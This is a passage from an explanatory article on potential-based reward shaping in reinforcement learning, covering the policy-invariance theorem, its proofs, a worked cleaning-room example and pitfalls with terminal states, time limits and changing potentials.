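# Potential-based reward shaping, and rewarding states versus rewarding changes in value

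## Rewards, returns and scores for states

Reward shaping adds rewards to a task so that a learning program finds good behavior sooner. It belongs to reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives numbers (rewards) that grade the results, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 built up complex behavior in animals by guiding them through simple actions.

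In potential-based reward shaping, the designer assigns a number to every state the agent can be in and adds a reward at each step equal to the discounted change in that number. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) formalized the method in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The added rewards do not change which policies are best, a property called policy invariance.

A designer who can score a situation has other ways to reward it, though. For example, someone who can score how clean a room is might reward a cleaning robot for the room's cleanliness at each moment, for every change in cleanliness, or only for improvements. These schemes look similar, but they can reward very different behavior. Explaining why requires a few definitions.

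### Markov decision processes and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a, s'). At each time step, the agent observes the state and picks an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, treat this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that affects the future.

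A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting. In general, it assigns probabilities to the actions available in each state. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state.

The agent's aim is to maximize its expected return, the discounted sum of rewards along a course of events:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward for the first step, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each further step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the first step, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum finite when the process never ends, so a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. It also favors reaching a goal sooner. The discount factor can also be read as the probability that the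 interaction continues after each step.

In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a robot gets a reward of +1 for escaping a maze and 0 otherwise, and its designer adds up the rewards without discounting. The robot shows no improvement because its return is 1 however long it takes to escape.

Tasks can be episodic or continuing. An episodic task, such as a game of chess, breaks into separate runs (episodes) that each end in a terminal state. A continuing task, such as controlling an industrial process, goes on without limit. One formula covers both under the convention that a terminal state leads only to itself and gives zero reward forever. Some tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, fit either description. An episodic version can give a reward of +1 for every step the pole stays up, and a continuing version can give −1 for each fall and discount future rewards.

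In a continuing task, adding a constant c to every reward raises every policy's return by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies doesn't change. In an episodic task, the constant is no longer added once the episode ends, so it affects the return of a policy with long episodes more than that of a policy with short ones, which can change the ranking.

### Values, advantages and optimal policies

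The state value V^π(s) is the expected return from starting in s and following π. A terminal state has value 0, since no reward follows it. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following π afterwards, which gives the relation

Q^π(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γV^π(s')],

where E is the average over the possible next states. The difference A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) is the advantage of the action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the three in terms of chess: V scores a position under a fixed way of playing, Q scores the position together with the next move, and the advantage is how much that move gains over the player's habit.

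A policy is optimal if its value in every state is at least as high as any other policy's. An MDP with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1 always has at least one deterministic optimal policy. There may be several optimal policies, but they all have the same state values, V*, and action values, Q*. An agent that knows Q* can act optimally by picking an action with the highest Q* in each state.

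Murphy illustrates these quantities with a corridor of three cells, where stepping off the bottom end earns 1 and stepping off the top end earns nothing. From the middle cell, the goal is two steps down. With γ = 1, both moves have a Q* of 1, so Q* can't be used to choose between them. They are equal because an agent that starts by going up can still turn round and collect the reward. With γ = 0.9, moving down is worth 0.9 and moving up is worth 0.729, because going up first wastes two steps.

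### The room

A smaller example lets us compare ways to reward an agent. A room is either Dirty or Clean. In Dirty, the agent can clean (which makes the room Clean) or wait (which changes nothing). In Clean, it can wait, spill something (which makes the room Dirty again), or leave (which takes it to the terminal state Done). Every action always succeeds. The task reward, R, is 1 for leaving and 0 for every other action, so the agent's task is to clean the room and leave. The agent starts in Dirty, and γ = 0.9.

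The designer also scores each state for cleanliness. The score, Φ, is 0 in Dirty, 2 in Clean and 0 in Done. It does not affect the agent's return under the task reward alone.

Three deterministic policies matter here. They all clean a dirty room and differ only in what they do with a clean one.

| Policy | Action in Clean | Course of events | Return from the task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | leave | Dirty, Clean, Done | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
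| Loiter | wait | Dirty, Clean, Clean, Clean, … | 0 |
| Churn | spill | Dirty, Clean, Dirty, Clean, … | 0 |

The last two policies are named after failures caused by badly chosen rewards. Loitering is staying in a high-scoring state to keep collecting reward, and churning is lowering the score and raising it again to be rewarded for the increase. The other three deterministic policies wait in Dirty and never get the room clean.

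Finish is the optimal policy here. The reward for leaving cannot arrive before the second step, so no policy can beat 0.9 from the start, and V*(Dirty) = 0.9. From Clean the reward is one step away, so V*(Clean) = 1. In Clean, Q* is 1 for leaving, 0.9 for waiting and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for spilling, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. The advantages of the three actions are therefore 0, −0.1 and −0.19. A single idle step reduces the return only slightly, and the return is zero only if the agent never leaves.

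### A value score is not V

The word "value" has two meanings here. V is a prediction of future reward, and it depends on the rewards, the discount factor and the policy. A value score such as Φ grades a state by some standard that may be unrelated to future reward.

Research on aligning software agents with human values uses scores of this second kind. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) defines a "value alignment function" that assigns a real number to each thing under evaluation, according to how far it promotes a given value. In its example of two driving routes, a short trip through a congested city center scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a slightly slower highway trip scores −2.1 and −1.2. An earlier work, *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies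 considering admissibility relaxation* (2024), has a "semantics function" that similarly scores single states, as Φ does in the room.

Setting Φ beside V* in the room shows how far apart the two can be:

| State | Value score Φ | Optimal state value V* |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty | 0 | 0.9 |
| Clean | 2 | 1 |
| Done | 0 | 0 |

Dirty and Done are equally bad by the cleanliness standard. But their V* values differ by nearly as much as those of any two states in this problem can, because the reward for leaving is still to come in Dirty and has already been received in Done. Dirty and Clean differ by 2 in score but only 0.1 in V*. Designers sometimes choose a score that estimates V*, but the definition of a score does not require it.

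A state's value V also differs from its reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream. The person may enjoy vegetables more, in which case eating them is rewarding in itself, or may dislike them and eat them for health, in which case eating them has a low reward but a high value. An observer who sees only the choice cannot tell which. In the paper's formal example, one state has a reward of −1 but a high value, because the agent must pass through it to reach a much larger reward. Marklund et al. argue that common methods for learning rewards from human choices confuse reward with value. A score that a designer writes by hand is ambiguous in the same way, because a high number may mean that a state is good in itself or that it is a useful step towards something else.

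### Why designers add rewards

Sutton and Barto broadly advise against adding to a task reward that already defines the goal. They say a chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for taking pieces or controlling the center, because it might otherwise find a way to take pieces even if it loses the game. In their view, the reward should specify what the agent is to achieve, and hints about how to achieve it belong elsewhere, such as in the program's initial estimates of value.

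Many task rewards are sparse. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) measures sparsity by the share of possible transitions that give a reward above the base reward, which is usually zero. When that share is tiny, an agent that starts out acting at random may go a very long time before it receives any feedback. The room is too small to have this problem. One of its five moves is rewarded, and an agent choosing at random among the available actions leaves after seven steps on average.

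Larger problems are harder to explore. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that purely random exploration can take exponentially long, and that even the best general-purpose exploration strategy must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once. Prior knowledge can reduce the amount of exploration needed. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a maze with the goal at one end. Without a hint it has to search nearly the whole maze, but a reward that indicates the right direction lets it ignore half.

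Molinghen and Lenaerts showed the effect in an experiment with learning agents. In their grid world, several agents must reach an exit by blocking laser beams for one another. Crossing the beams is essential but brings no reward. The researchers added a shared reward for the first time each agent crossed each beam in an episode, using the potential-based form to keep the optimal policy the same. Over 30 training runs, agents with the added reward learned a good policy much faster than those without it. When the researchers delayed the added reward by up to four steps after the crossing, the policies got worse as the delay grew.

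Sparse rewards are only part of the difficulty, however. On another small map, the same researchers closed off some unrewarded moves, which raised the share of moves that were rewarded. An agent exploring at random then reached the exit less often. Rewarding the agent soon after a necessary step seems to help more than raising the share of rewarded moves.

Practitioners have mostly not followed the textbook advice. Gupta and colleagues found that designers of applied systems commonly handcraft detailed rewards and rarely use the potential-based form, which would protect the original goal. *ARMS* (2026), a paper on shaping for groups of agents, accordingly defines reward shaping broadly. Under its definition, the new reward may add to the task reward or replace it, and although its main purpose is to speed up learning, it may change the policy the agent learns.

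### Ways to pay for a score

Suppose the designer of the room decides to use the cleanliness score. For a move from state s to state s', the candidates are these, each paid on top of the task reward:

- Level reward: Φ(s'), the score of the state reached.
- Raw difference reward: Φ(s') − Φ(s), the change in score, with losses counted as well as gains.
- Gains-only reward: the increase in score if there is one, and otherwise nothing.
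- Record reward: a payment only when the score passes its highest value so far in the episode.
- Shaping term: γΦ(s') − Φ(s), the discounted difference. A score that enters the reward only in this way is a potential.

Four of these can be computed from s and s' alone. The record reward depends on the history of the episode, so the state has to include the highest score reached so far to keep the process Markov. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, makes similar distinctions between bonuses that repeat at every step, bonuses that come once at a milestone, and potential-based shaping.

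## The potential-based shaping theorem

Suppose a designer adds a reward F(s, a, s') to the task reward R, so the agent learns from R' = R + F. The states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. Training pushes the agent to do well under R', but the designer wants it to do well under R. Ng and colleagues worked out which choices of F ensure that an agent that does well under R' also does well under R.

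They call F potential-based if it is the shaping term of some potential Φ, so that for every transition

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Their theorem has two halves:

- Sufficiency: if F is potential-based, the optimal policies under R' are exactly the optimal policies under R.
- Necessity: if F is not potential-based, there are transition probabilities and a task reward R for which no optimal policy under R' is optimal under R.

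The necessity half follows the wording of the course notes *Inverse RL*. The sufficiency half holds for any Φ, task reward, and transition probabilities.

The theorem covers MDPs with finitely many states and actions. If γ = 1, it also assumes a terminal state that the agent reaches with probability 1 under every policy. Terminal states need some care even when γ is below 1, and the potential must stay fixed during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit a similar result to Porteus, who called it the transformation method in 1975.

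### Proof by adding up the rewards

Take any course of events s₀, s₁, s₂, … The shaping term for the first step is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). For the second step it is γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which discounting turns into γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). When we add the two, γΦ(s₁) cancels. The same happens at every later step (this is telescoping), so after n steps the shaping terms add up to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

With γ below 1, γⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows. Φ can't grow to make up for it, because there are only finitely many states. Over the whole course of events, the return under R' is therefore

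G' = G − Φ(s₀).

The agent's actions don't affect the starting state s₀. Shaping changes the return of every trajectory from a given start by the same amount, so every policy's expected return changes by that amount and the same policies remain optimal.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares the shaping term to a conservative force in physics. The energy needed to move an object against such a force depends on where the object starts and ends but not on the route.

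With the cleanliness score as the potential (2 in Clean, 0 elsewhere), the rewards in the room become:

| Move | Task reward | Shaping term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty to Clean (clean) | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Dirty to Dirty (wait) | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Clean to Clean (wait) | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Clean to Dirty (spill) | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −2 |
| Clean to Done (leave) | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −1 |

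The three policies that clean the room then have these returns from Dirty:

- Finish collects 1.8 and then −1, for a return of 1.8 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
- Loiter collects 1.8 and then −0.2 at every later step. An endless run of −0.2 is worth −0.2/(1 − 0.9) = −2 when it begins, or −1.8 one step earlier, so the return is 0.
- Churn alternates between 1.8 and −2. Each pair is worth 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0, so the return is 0.

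These are the same returns the policies had without shaping, because Φ(Dirty) = 0. If Φ(Dirty) were 5, all three returns would be 5 lower.

An agent that looked only at its next reward would stay in Clean, because waiting there brings −0.2 while leaving, the one action the task rewards, now brings −1. But an agent that stays still incurs the penalty of 2 for giving up the clean room, spread over many steps, and never collects the 1 for leaving.

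### Proof from the Bellman equation

A second proof works with the values of actions. The optimal action values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max Q\*(s', a')],

where the maximum is over the actions a' available in s'. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action afterwards.

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the average, add γΦ(s') and take it away again:

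Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s', a') − Φ(s'))].

The last Φ(s') can sit inside the maximum because it is the same for every a'. The first three terms in the average are now the shaped reward R'. If we write Q'(s, a) for Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s), the equation becomes

Q'(s, a) = E[R'(s, a, s') + γ max Q'(s', a')].

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped problem. With γ below 1 it has only one solution, so the optimal action values under R' are

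Q'(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s).

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the action with the highest value stays the same. In Clean, for example, the values of leaving, waiting and spilling fall from 1, 0.9 and 0.81 to −1, −1.1 and −1.19.

### The result holds for every policy

The telescoping proof holds for any policy π, optimal or not, so under R' the action values are Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s) and the state values are V^π(s) − Φ(s). The notes *Reward Shaping* prove the same result for tasks of fixed length by working backwards from the last step.

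It follows that advantages do not change, because Φ(s) drops out of the difference between an action value and a state value.

Near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too. If a policy falls 0.05 short of the best possible return under R', it also falls 0.05 short under R. This matters because learning algorithms often stop before they reach an optimal policy. For this reason, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) suggests that it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, not just the set of best ones. Potential-based shaping preserves this order and the differences in return between policies.

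### Loops can earn shaping reward

People often explain the theorem by saying that an agent can't gain from going in a loop. Wiewiora (2003) writes in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that no cycle of states yields a net benefit from shaping. Parr (2024) puts it more carefully in the university lecture *Shaping*, saying that the shaping terms around any loop add up to zero when γ = 1.

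When γ is below 1, they usually don't. A loop of n steps that starts and ends in s earns

γⁿΦ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s).

If Φ(s) is positive, the loop costs the agent something. If Φ(s) is negative, the loop pays.

To see a loop that pays, lower the room's scores for Dirty and Clean by 2, so that Φ is −2 in Dirty and 0 in Clean and Done. The shortest loop is to wait in Dirty, which now earns 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 each time. This looks like an incentive to leave the room dirty. But compare the totals:

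- Waiting forever earns 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.
- Cleaning at once earns 0 + 2 = 2, and no shaping reward after that.
- Waiting once and then cleaning earns 0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.

The agent gains 0.2 by waiting and loses 0.2 because the shaping reward for cleaning arrives a step later. In general, the shaping reward from a loop exactly offsets the loss from delaying the shaping rewards that follow. A loop may therefore give the agent shaping reward, but it can't raise the total. With other bonuses, looping can raise the total, and one program learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles as a result.

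Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that single steps can mislead in other ways. When potentials are positive, a small improvement earns a negative reward if Φ rises by less than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ. With γ = 0.9 and Φ(s) = 2, that is any rise smaller than about 0.22. When potentials are negative, a small decline can earn a positive reward. Both effects can send the agent the wrong way early in training, though they don't change the optimal policy. To fix this, the paper uses a potential that grows exponentially with the designer's original score, so that the smallest rise in score that earns a positive reward is the same at every level.

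### Why no other bonus is always safe

The necessity half is easiest to see for a bonus F that depends on the action. Suppose actions a and b both lead from s to the same next state, and F gives 1 for a and 0 for b. F can't be potential-based, because a potential-based term depends only on the two states. If the task reward is 0 for a and 0.5 for b, adding F changes the best action from b to a.

A more general argument covers every bonus. Suppose that from each state s, every endless course of events collects the same discounted total of F, and call that total c(s). Splitting off the first step gives

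c(s) = F(s, a, s') + γc(s'),

so F(s, a, s') = c(s) − γc(s'). This is a shaping term with Φ = −c. So if F is not potential-based, there must be two courses of events that start in the same state and collect different totals. We can then construct an environment where the agent chooses between them, and a task reward that favors the one with the smaller bonus by less than the difference in bonuses. The added reward reverses the agent's choice.

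This argument lets us pick any environment, but a designer usually knows something about the real one, such as that a robot can't pass through walls. Jenner and colleagues asked whether such knowledge makes other bonuses safe. They start from a list of the transitions that might be possible and require the optimal policies to stay the same only in environments that fit the list. Potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition, provided the list has what they call distinguishing actions, meaning that whenever two different states could follow a state s, there are two different actions that could lead to them. Without such a condition, the result can fail. For example, if the agent has only one action in every state, no bonus can change the optimal policy.

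The necessity result still allows some other bonuses to be harmless in a given task. Ng and colleagues say that other changes may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the MDP. In the room, suppose the designer adds only a bonus b each time the agent waits in Clean. This bonus is not potential-based, because giving b for waiting would require Φ(Clean) to be −10b, and the shaping term would then also give 10b for leaving.

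From Clean, waiting forever earns 10b and leaving earns 1. At b = 0.05, waiting forever earns 0.5, so Finish is optimal, but at b = 0.2 it earns 2 and the agent should never leave. The turning point is b = 0.1, which equals the return the agent loses under the task reward by idling for one step. A designer who knows the task reward and the transitions can check this in advance, but the potential-based form makes the check unnecessary.

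Even the harmless bonus changes how the other policies compare. With b = 0.05, Loiter's return from Dirty rises from 0 to 0.45, while Churn's stays at 0. An agent that stopped learning at Loiter would seem halfway to the optimum, though it never completes the task.

### What different reward changes preserve

Skalse and colleagues studied the case where the environment is fixed. They worked out which changes to a reward function preserve each of several things calculated from it, such as action values or optimal policies. Besides shaping, the changes most relevant here are positive scaling, which multiplies all rewards by the same positive number, and redistribution, which changes the rewards for different outcomes of an action but keeps their average. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability and earns 1 both times, redistribution could make the rewards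 0 and 2.

| Calculated from the reward | Potential-based shaping | Redistribution | Positive scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of optimal policies | same | same | same |
| Advantages | same | same | changes |
| Softmax policies | same | same | changes |
| Action values | changes | same | changes |
| Returns of complete courses of events | same only if Φ is 0 in every starting state | changes | changes |
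| Preferences between gambles over complete courses of events | same only if Φ is equal in all starting states | changes | same |
| Noisy comparisons of partial courses of events | changes | changes | changes |

A softmax policy gives every action some probability and favors actions with higher values. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the values of actions in the same state. Potential-based shaping doesn't change those differences, so it leaves the policy unchanged. Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping also preserves the policies of agents trained to keep their actions partly random, a common way to encourage exploration.

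The last row matters when people train an agent by comparing short clips of its behavior. A clip ends before the shaping terms have fully canceled, so its return still includes γⁿΦ(sₙ). In the room example, suppose one clip shows the agent cleaning and another shows it waiting in Dirty. Both earn 0 under the task reward, but under the shaped reward with the original potential, the first earns 1.8 and the second earns 0. A judge who followed the shaped reward would prefer the first clip, while a judge who followed the task reward would be indifferent. Clip comparisons can therefore distinguish reward functions that have the same optimal policies.

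For the set of optimal policies, the paper gives an exact test. A new reward R₂ preserves the set if and only if there is a function Ψ on states such that

E[R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action was optimal under the old reward. Ψ is then the optimal state value under the new reward. The bonus of 0.05 for waiting in Clean passes the test if we take Ψ to be the room's V\*. The left-hand side in Clean is 1 for leaving, 0.95 for waiting and 0.81 for spilling, and Ψ(Clean) is 1.

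The test depends on the transition probabilities, so a change that passes in one environment may fail in another. Skalse and colleagues show that if two reward functions differ only by a redistribution in a training environment, their average rewards in a new environment can differ by any amount wherever the transitions have changed. A designer who trains a robot in an imperfect simulator would face this risk. Potential-based shaping avoids it because the cancellation does not depend on which transitions are likely.

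### The 1999 grid-world experiments

The theorem doesn't establish whether shaping helps an agent learn. Ng and colleagues tested this in grid worlds and found that potentials based on distance and on subgoals could substantially reduce learning time.

In the first experiment, the agent starts in one corner of a square grid and must reach the opposite corner. It tries to move north, south, east or west. The move succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent goes in a random direction. Each step gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting.

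The researchers built the potential from a rough estimate of V\*. An agent heading for the goal gets about 0.8 cells closer per step, so the number of steps still needed is about the distance divided by 0.8:

Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal)/0.8.

Distance here counts horizontal and vertical moves. The experiment compared agents with no shaping, with Φ₀ and with half of Φ₀.

A short calculation suggests why this should help. Moving one cell closer to the goal raises Φ₀ by 1.25. Away from the walls, the random moves bring the agent closer as often as they take it farther away, so trying to move towards the goal gains 0.8 cells on average. The average shaping reward is then 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, which cancels the −1 for the step. Trying to move away from the goal gives a total of −2 on average. With half of Φ₀, the average totals are −0.5 and −1.5. With either potential, the agent gets evidence about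 the right direction from its first steps. Without shaping, every step gives −1 until the agent reaches the goal.

In the second experiment, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state recorded which flags it had collected. One potential was

Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t,

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed. Reaching the goal counts as a fifth subgoal. The formula amounts to assuming that the five stages take equally long and that the agent is halfway through the current one. At the start, it puts the remaining work at 90% of t. Each flag lowers this by 20 percentage points, so collecting a flag earns a shaping reward of t/5. The researchers also tested a more finely tuned estimate.

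### The ideal potential

Both experiments used estimates of V\* for a reason. If Φ equals V\* exactly, the average shaped reward for taking action a in state s is

E[R(s, a, s') + γV\*(s')] − V\*(s) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s),

which is the advantage of the action. Optimal actions earn 0 on average and all others earn less, so the agent can find the best action by looking only one step ahead.

With V\* as the potential in the room example, cleaning in Dirty earns 0 and waiting there earns −0.09. In Clean, leaving earns 0 and the other two actions earn less. The cleanliness score, by comparison, gave −1 for leaving and −0.2 for waiting. Both potentials leave Finish optimal, but only V\* gives the right action the highest immediate reward.

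Parr explains the benefit another way, using value iteration, which calculates optimal state values by repeatedly updating each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. With Φ = V\*, the optimal state values of the shaped problem are all 0. Value iteration usually starts from 0, so it converges in one round.

A designer who knew V\* would already have solved the problem, so in practice the potential is an estimate. A poor estimate can slow learning and waste exploration, but Parr notes that the damage is limited because the optimal policy doesn't change.

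Even V\* does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko used it as the potential for a Q-learning agent in a 25-by-25 grid. Q-learning keeps an estimate of Q\* for each state and action and corrects it after every step. When all the estimates started at 1 or at −1, the agent did not converge within 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly but took much longer to become stable.

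The reason is that the agent compares each reward with its current estimates. If these are too high, even the right action earns less than estimated, and the agent has to try every action, perhaps several times, before it can tell which is best. If they are too low, a mistake can earn more than estimated, and the agent repeats it. The best initial estimate is just below 0, between the reward for an optimal action and the reward for the mildest mistake.

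### Shaping as a choice of starting estimates

Wiewiora proved that the link between shaping and starting estimates is exact. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s', Q-learning makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)].

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the term in brackets is the error in the old estimate. Suppose one learner starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping term on top of the task reward, while another starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward. If both go through the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts at every step.

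The proof is by induction. Suppose the two learners have made equal changes to their estimates so far. Then the second learner's estimates are higher than the first's by Φ in every state. This adds γΦ(s') to its error through the estimate for the next state and subtracts Φ(s) through the estimate for the current one. The first learner's error contains the same two terms, because they are its shaping reward. The errors are equal, so the next changes are equal as well.

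We can follow this in the room with the original potential, Q₀ = 0 and α = 0.5. Both learners first clean the room:

- The first has an error of 1.8, all of it from the shaping term, and raises its estimate for cleaning from 0 to 0.9.
- The second receives no reward but has a starting estimate of 2 in Clean. Its error is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and its estimate also rises from 0 to 0.9.

Both then leave. The first receives 1 − 2 = −1, so its estimate for leaving falls from 0 to −0.5. The second receives 1 but had estimated 2, so its error is also −1 and its estimate falls from 2 to 1.5. The two estimates still differ by Φ(Clean) = 2.

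The learners also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, since Φ(s) adds the same amount to each of those estimates. Wiewiora notes that almost all methods in use do this, including always taking the action with the highest estimate, doing so with occasional random actions, and softmax. The result extends to related algorithms such as Sarsa. Wiewiora therefore recommends using the potential as the starting estimates and leaving out the shaping rewards for problems with a manageable number of separate states.

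A potential in effect sets the learner's starting value estimates, so a badly chosen one can make learning very slow. When the task is to reach a goal, a learner whose estimates start too low may take exponentially long to find the goal for the first time. If the estimates start too high and actions have predictable results, that time grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions.

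The equivalence assumes that the potential stays fixed and that the learner stores a separate estimate for each state and action. A neural network doesn't store estimates this way, so a designer can't simply enter the potential as its starting estimates, and shaping rewards are easier to use. Müller and Kudenko sampled the outputs of untrained networks and found estimates that were usually between −1 and 1. They also point out that training can change a network's estimates for states the agent has never visited.

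Müller and Kudenko propose adjusting the potential to suit the starting estimates. If every estimate starts at q, the first update raises an estimate only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)q. The designer can add a constant to Φ in every nonterminal state. This changes the shaped reward by the same amount for every step between those states and doesn't affect which of them the potential favors. With the right constant, steps towards the goal raise the agent's estimates and steps away from it lower them.

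They tested this in a grid world with a reward of 1 at the goal and a potential based on the distance to the goal. For each of three starting estimates (−1, 0 and 1), only the matching constant led to an optimal policy within 250,000 steps. They also tested it with a neural network on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Each step gives a reward of −1, and they used the car's speed as the potential. The best policies came from the constant that raised each step's reward by 1, which offset the −1.

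The constant can cause problems at the end of an episode, because a terminal state must keep a potential of 0. In a second version of the grid world, with a reward of −1 for every step, the matching constant made the potentials of all other states strongly negative, so ending an episode in any state brought a large reward. The agent learned very quickly in some runs, but in others it kept returning to a state where the time limit had once ended an episode, and it did not learn to reach the goal during training.

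## Conditions the theorem needs

In the telescoping proof, the agent receives γΦ(s) for arriving in state s and loses Φ(s) on its next step. The two amounts cancel after discounting. The guarantee holds only if every potential added to the reward is later subtracted, using the learner's own discount factor. This fails if the episode ends before the subtraction, if the potential changes between the two steps, or if the potential depends on the agent's action. Each problem can be fixed, although some fixes slow learning.

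### Terminal states

Over n steps, the shaping terms sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first term shrinks to zero if the episode goes on forever, but it stays in the return if the episode ends after n steps. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this remaining term can change the best policy, because the agent's actions determine where and when the episode ends.

In the room, the potential of Done has been 0 so far. A designer might well choose 2 instead, since the room is still clean after the agent leaves. Another designer might choose −2 to discourage the agent from leaving early. Finish takes two steps, so its leftover is 0.81 × Φ(Done):

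| Φ(Done) | Shaped reward for leaving | Leftover | Return of Finish | Return of Loiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.62 | 2.52 | 0 |
| −2 | −2.8 | −1.62 | −0.72 | 0 |

With Φ(Done) = 2, Finish gets extra reward, but it was already the best policy. Never finishing becomes better than finishing when Φ(Done) is below about −1.11, for example at −2.

A positive terminal potential can also do harm when an episode can end in more than one state. In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two terminal states. The first gives a task reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the last step earns 1,000γ in the first case and 100 + 10γ in the second, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

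Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops ensures that the total discounted shaping reward doesn't depend on the agent's route, because the last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent still holds. A state that ends one episode but not another can keep its usual potential in the other. Grześ had earlier suggested paying no shaping reward on the last step, but this leaves γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁), which still depends on the route.

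The theorem allows any potential because it treats a terminal state as one that leads to itself forever. If a program kept adding the shaping term there, the agent would receive −(1 − γ)Φ(Done) at every later step. With discounting, these rewards would add up to −Φ(Done) and cancel the leftover exactly. But programs stop at the end of the episode, so the agent never receives them.

The mistake is easy to miss in a proof. *PhysEDA* (2026), which applies shaping to chip design, proves invariance by comparing trajectories that share a starting state and an end state. But in its task, the agent's actions determine the final layout. Unless all finished layouts have the same potential, shaping adds more to the return for some layouts than for others.

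### Time limits

Many training programs also stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. Suppose the room has a two-step limit and Φ(Done) = 0. Loiter cleans the room, waits once and is still in Clean when the episode stops. Its return is 1.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.62, compared with 0.9 for Finish. Loiter stays ahead for any limit from two to seven steps. With longer limits, discounting makes the leftover potential too small to keep it ahead.

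Grześ's fix also works here. If the potential is treated as zero when time runs out, Loiter's last step gives a reward of −2 and its return drops back to 0. Müller and Kudenko also require a zero potential at a time limit.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, instead keep the usual potential at the limit. If the task really ends at the limit, the potential should be zero. If the limit only divides up a longer task, the learner should add its own estimate of the reward still to come. With shaping, the correct estimate for state s is V(s) − Φ(s), and the −Φ(s) cancels the Φ(s) left over from the shaping rewards. Setting the potential to zero as well would subtract Φ(s) twice.

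Long limits make the choice less important. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used a limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99, so the leftover was at most about 4% of the largest potential (0.99³²⁴ ≈ 0.04).

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential while the agent learns. For example, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps refining its potential throughout training with the help of a model that interprets images and text. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed how to do this safely. Let Φₖ be the version in use when the agent arrives in its k-th state. The shaping term for the next step is then

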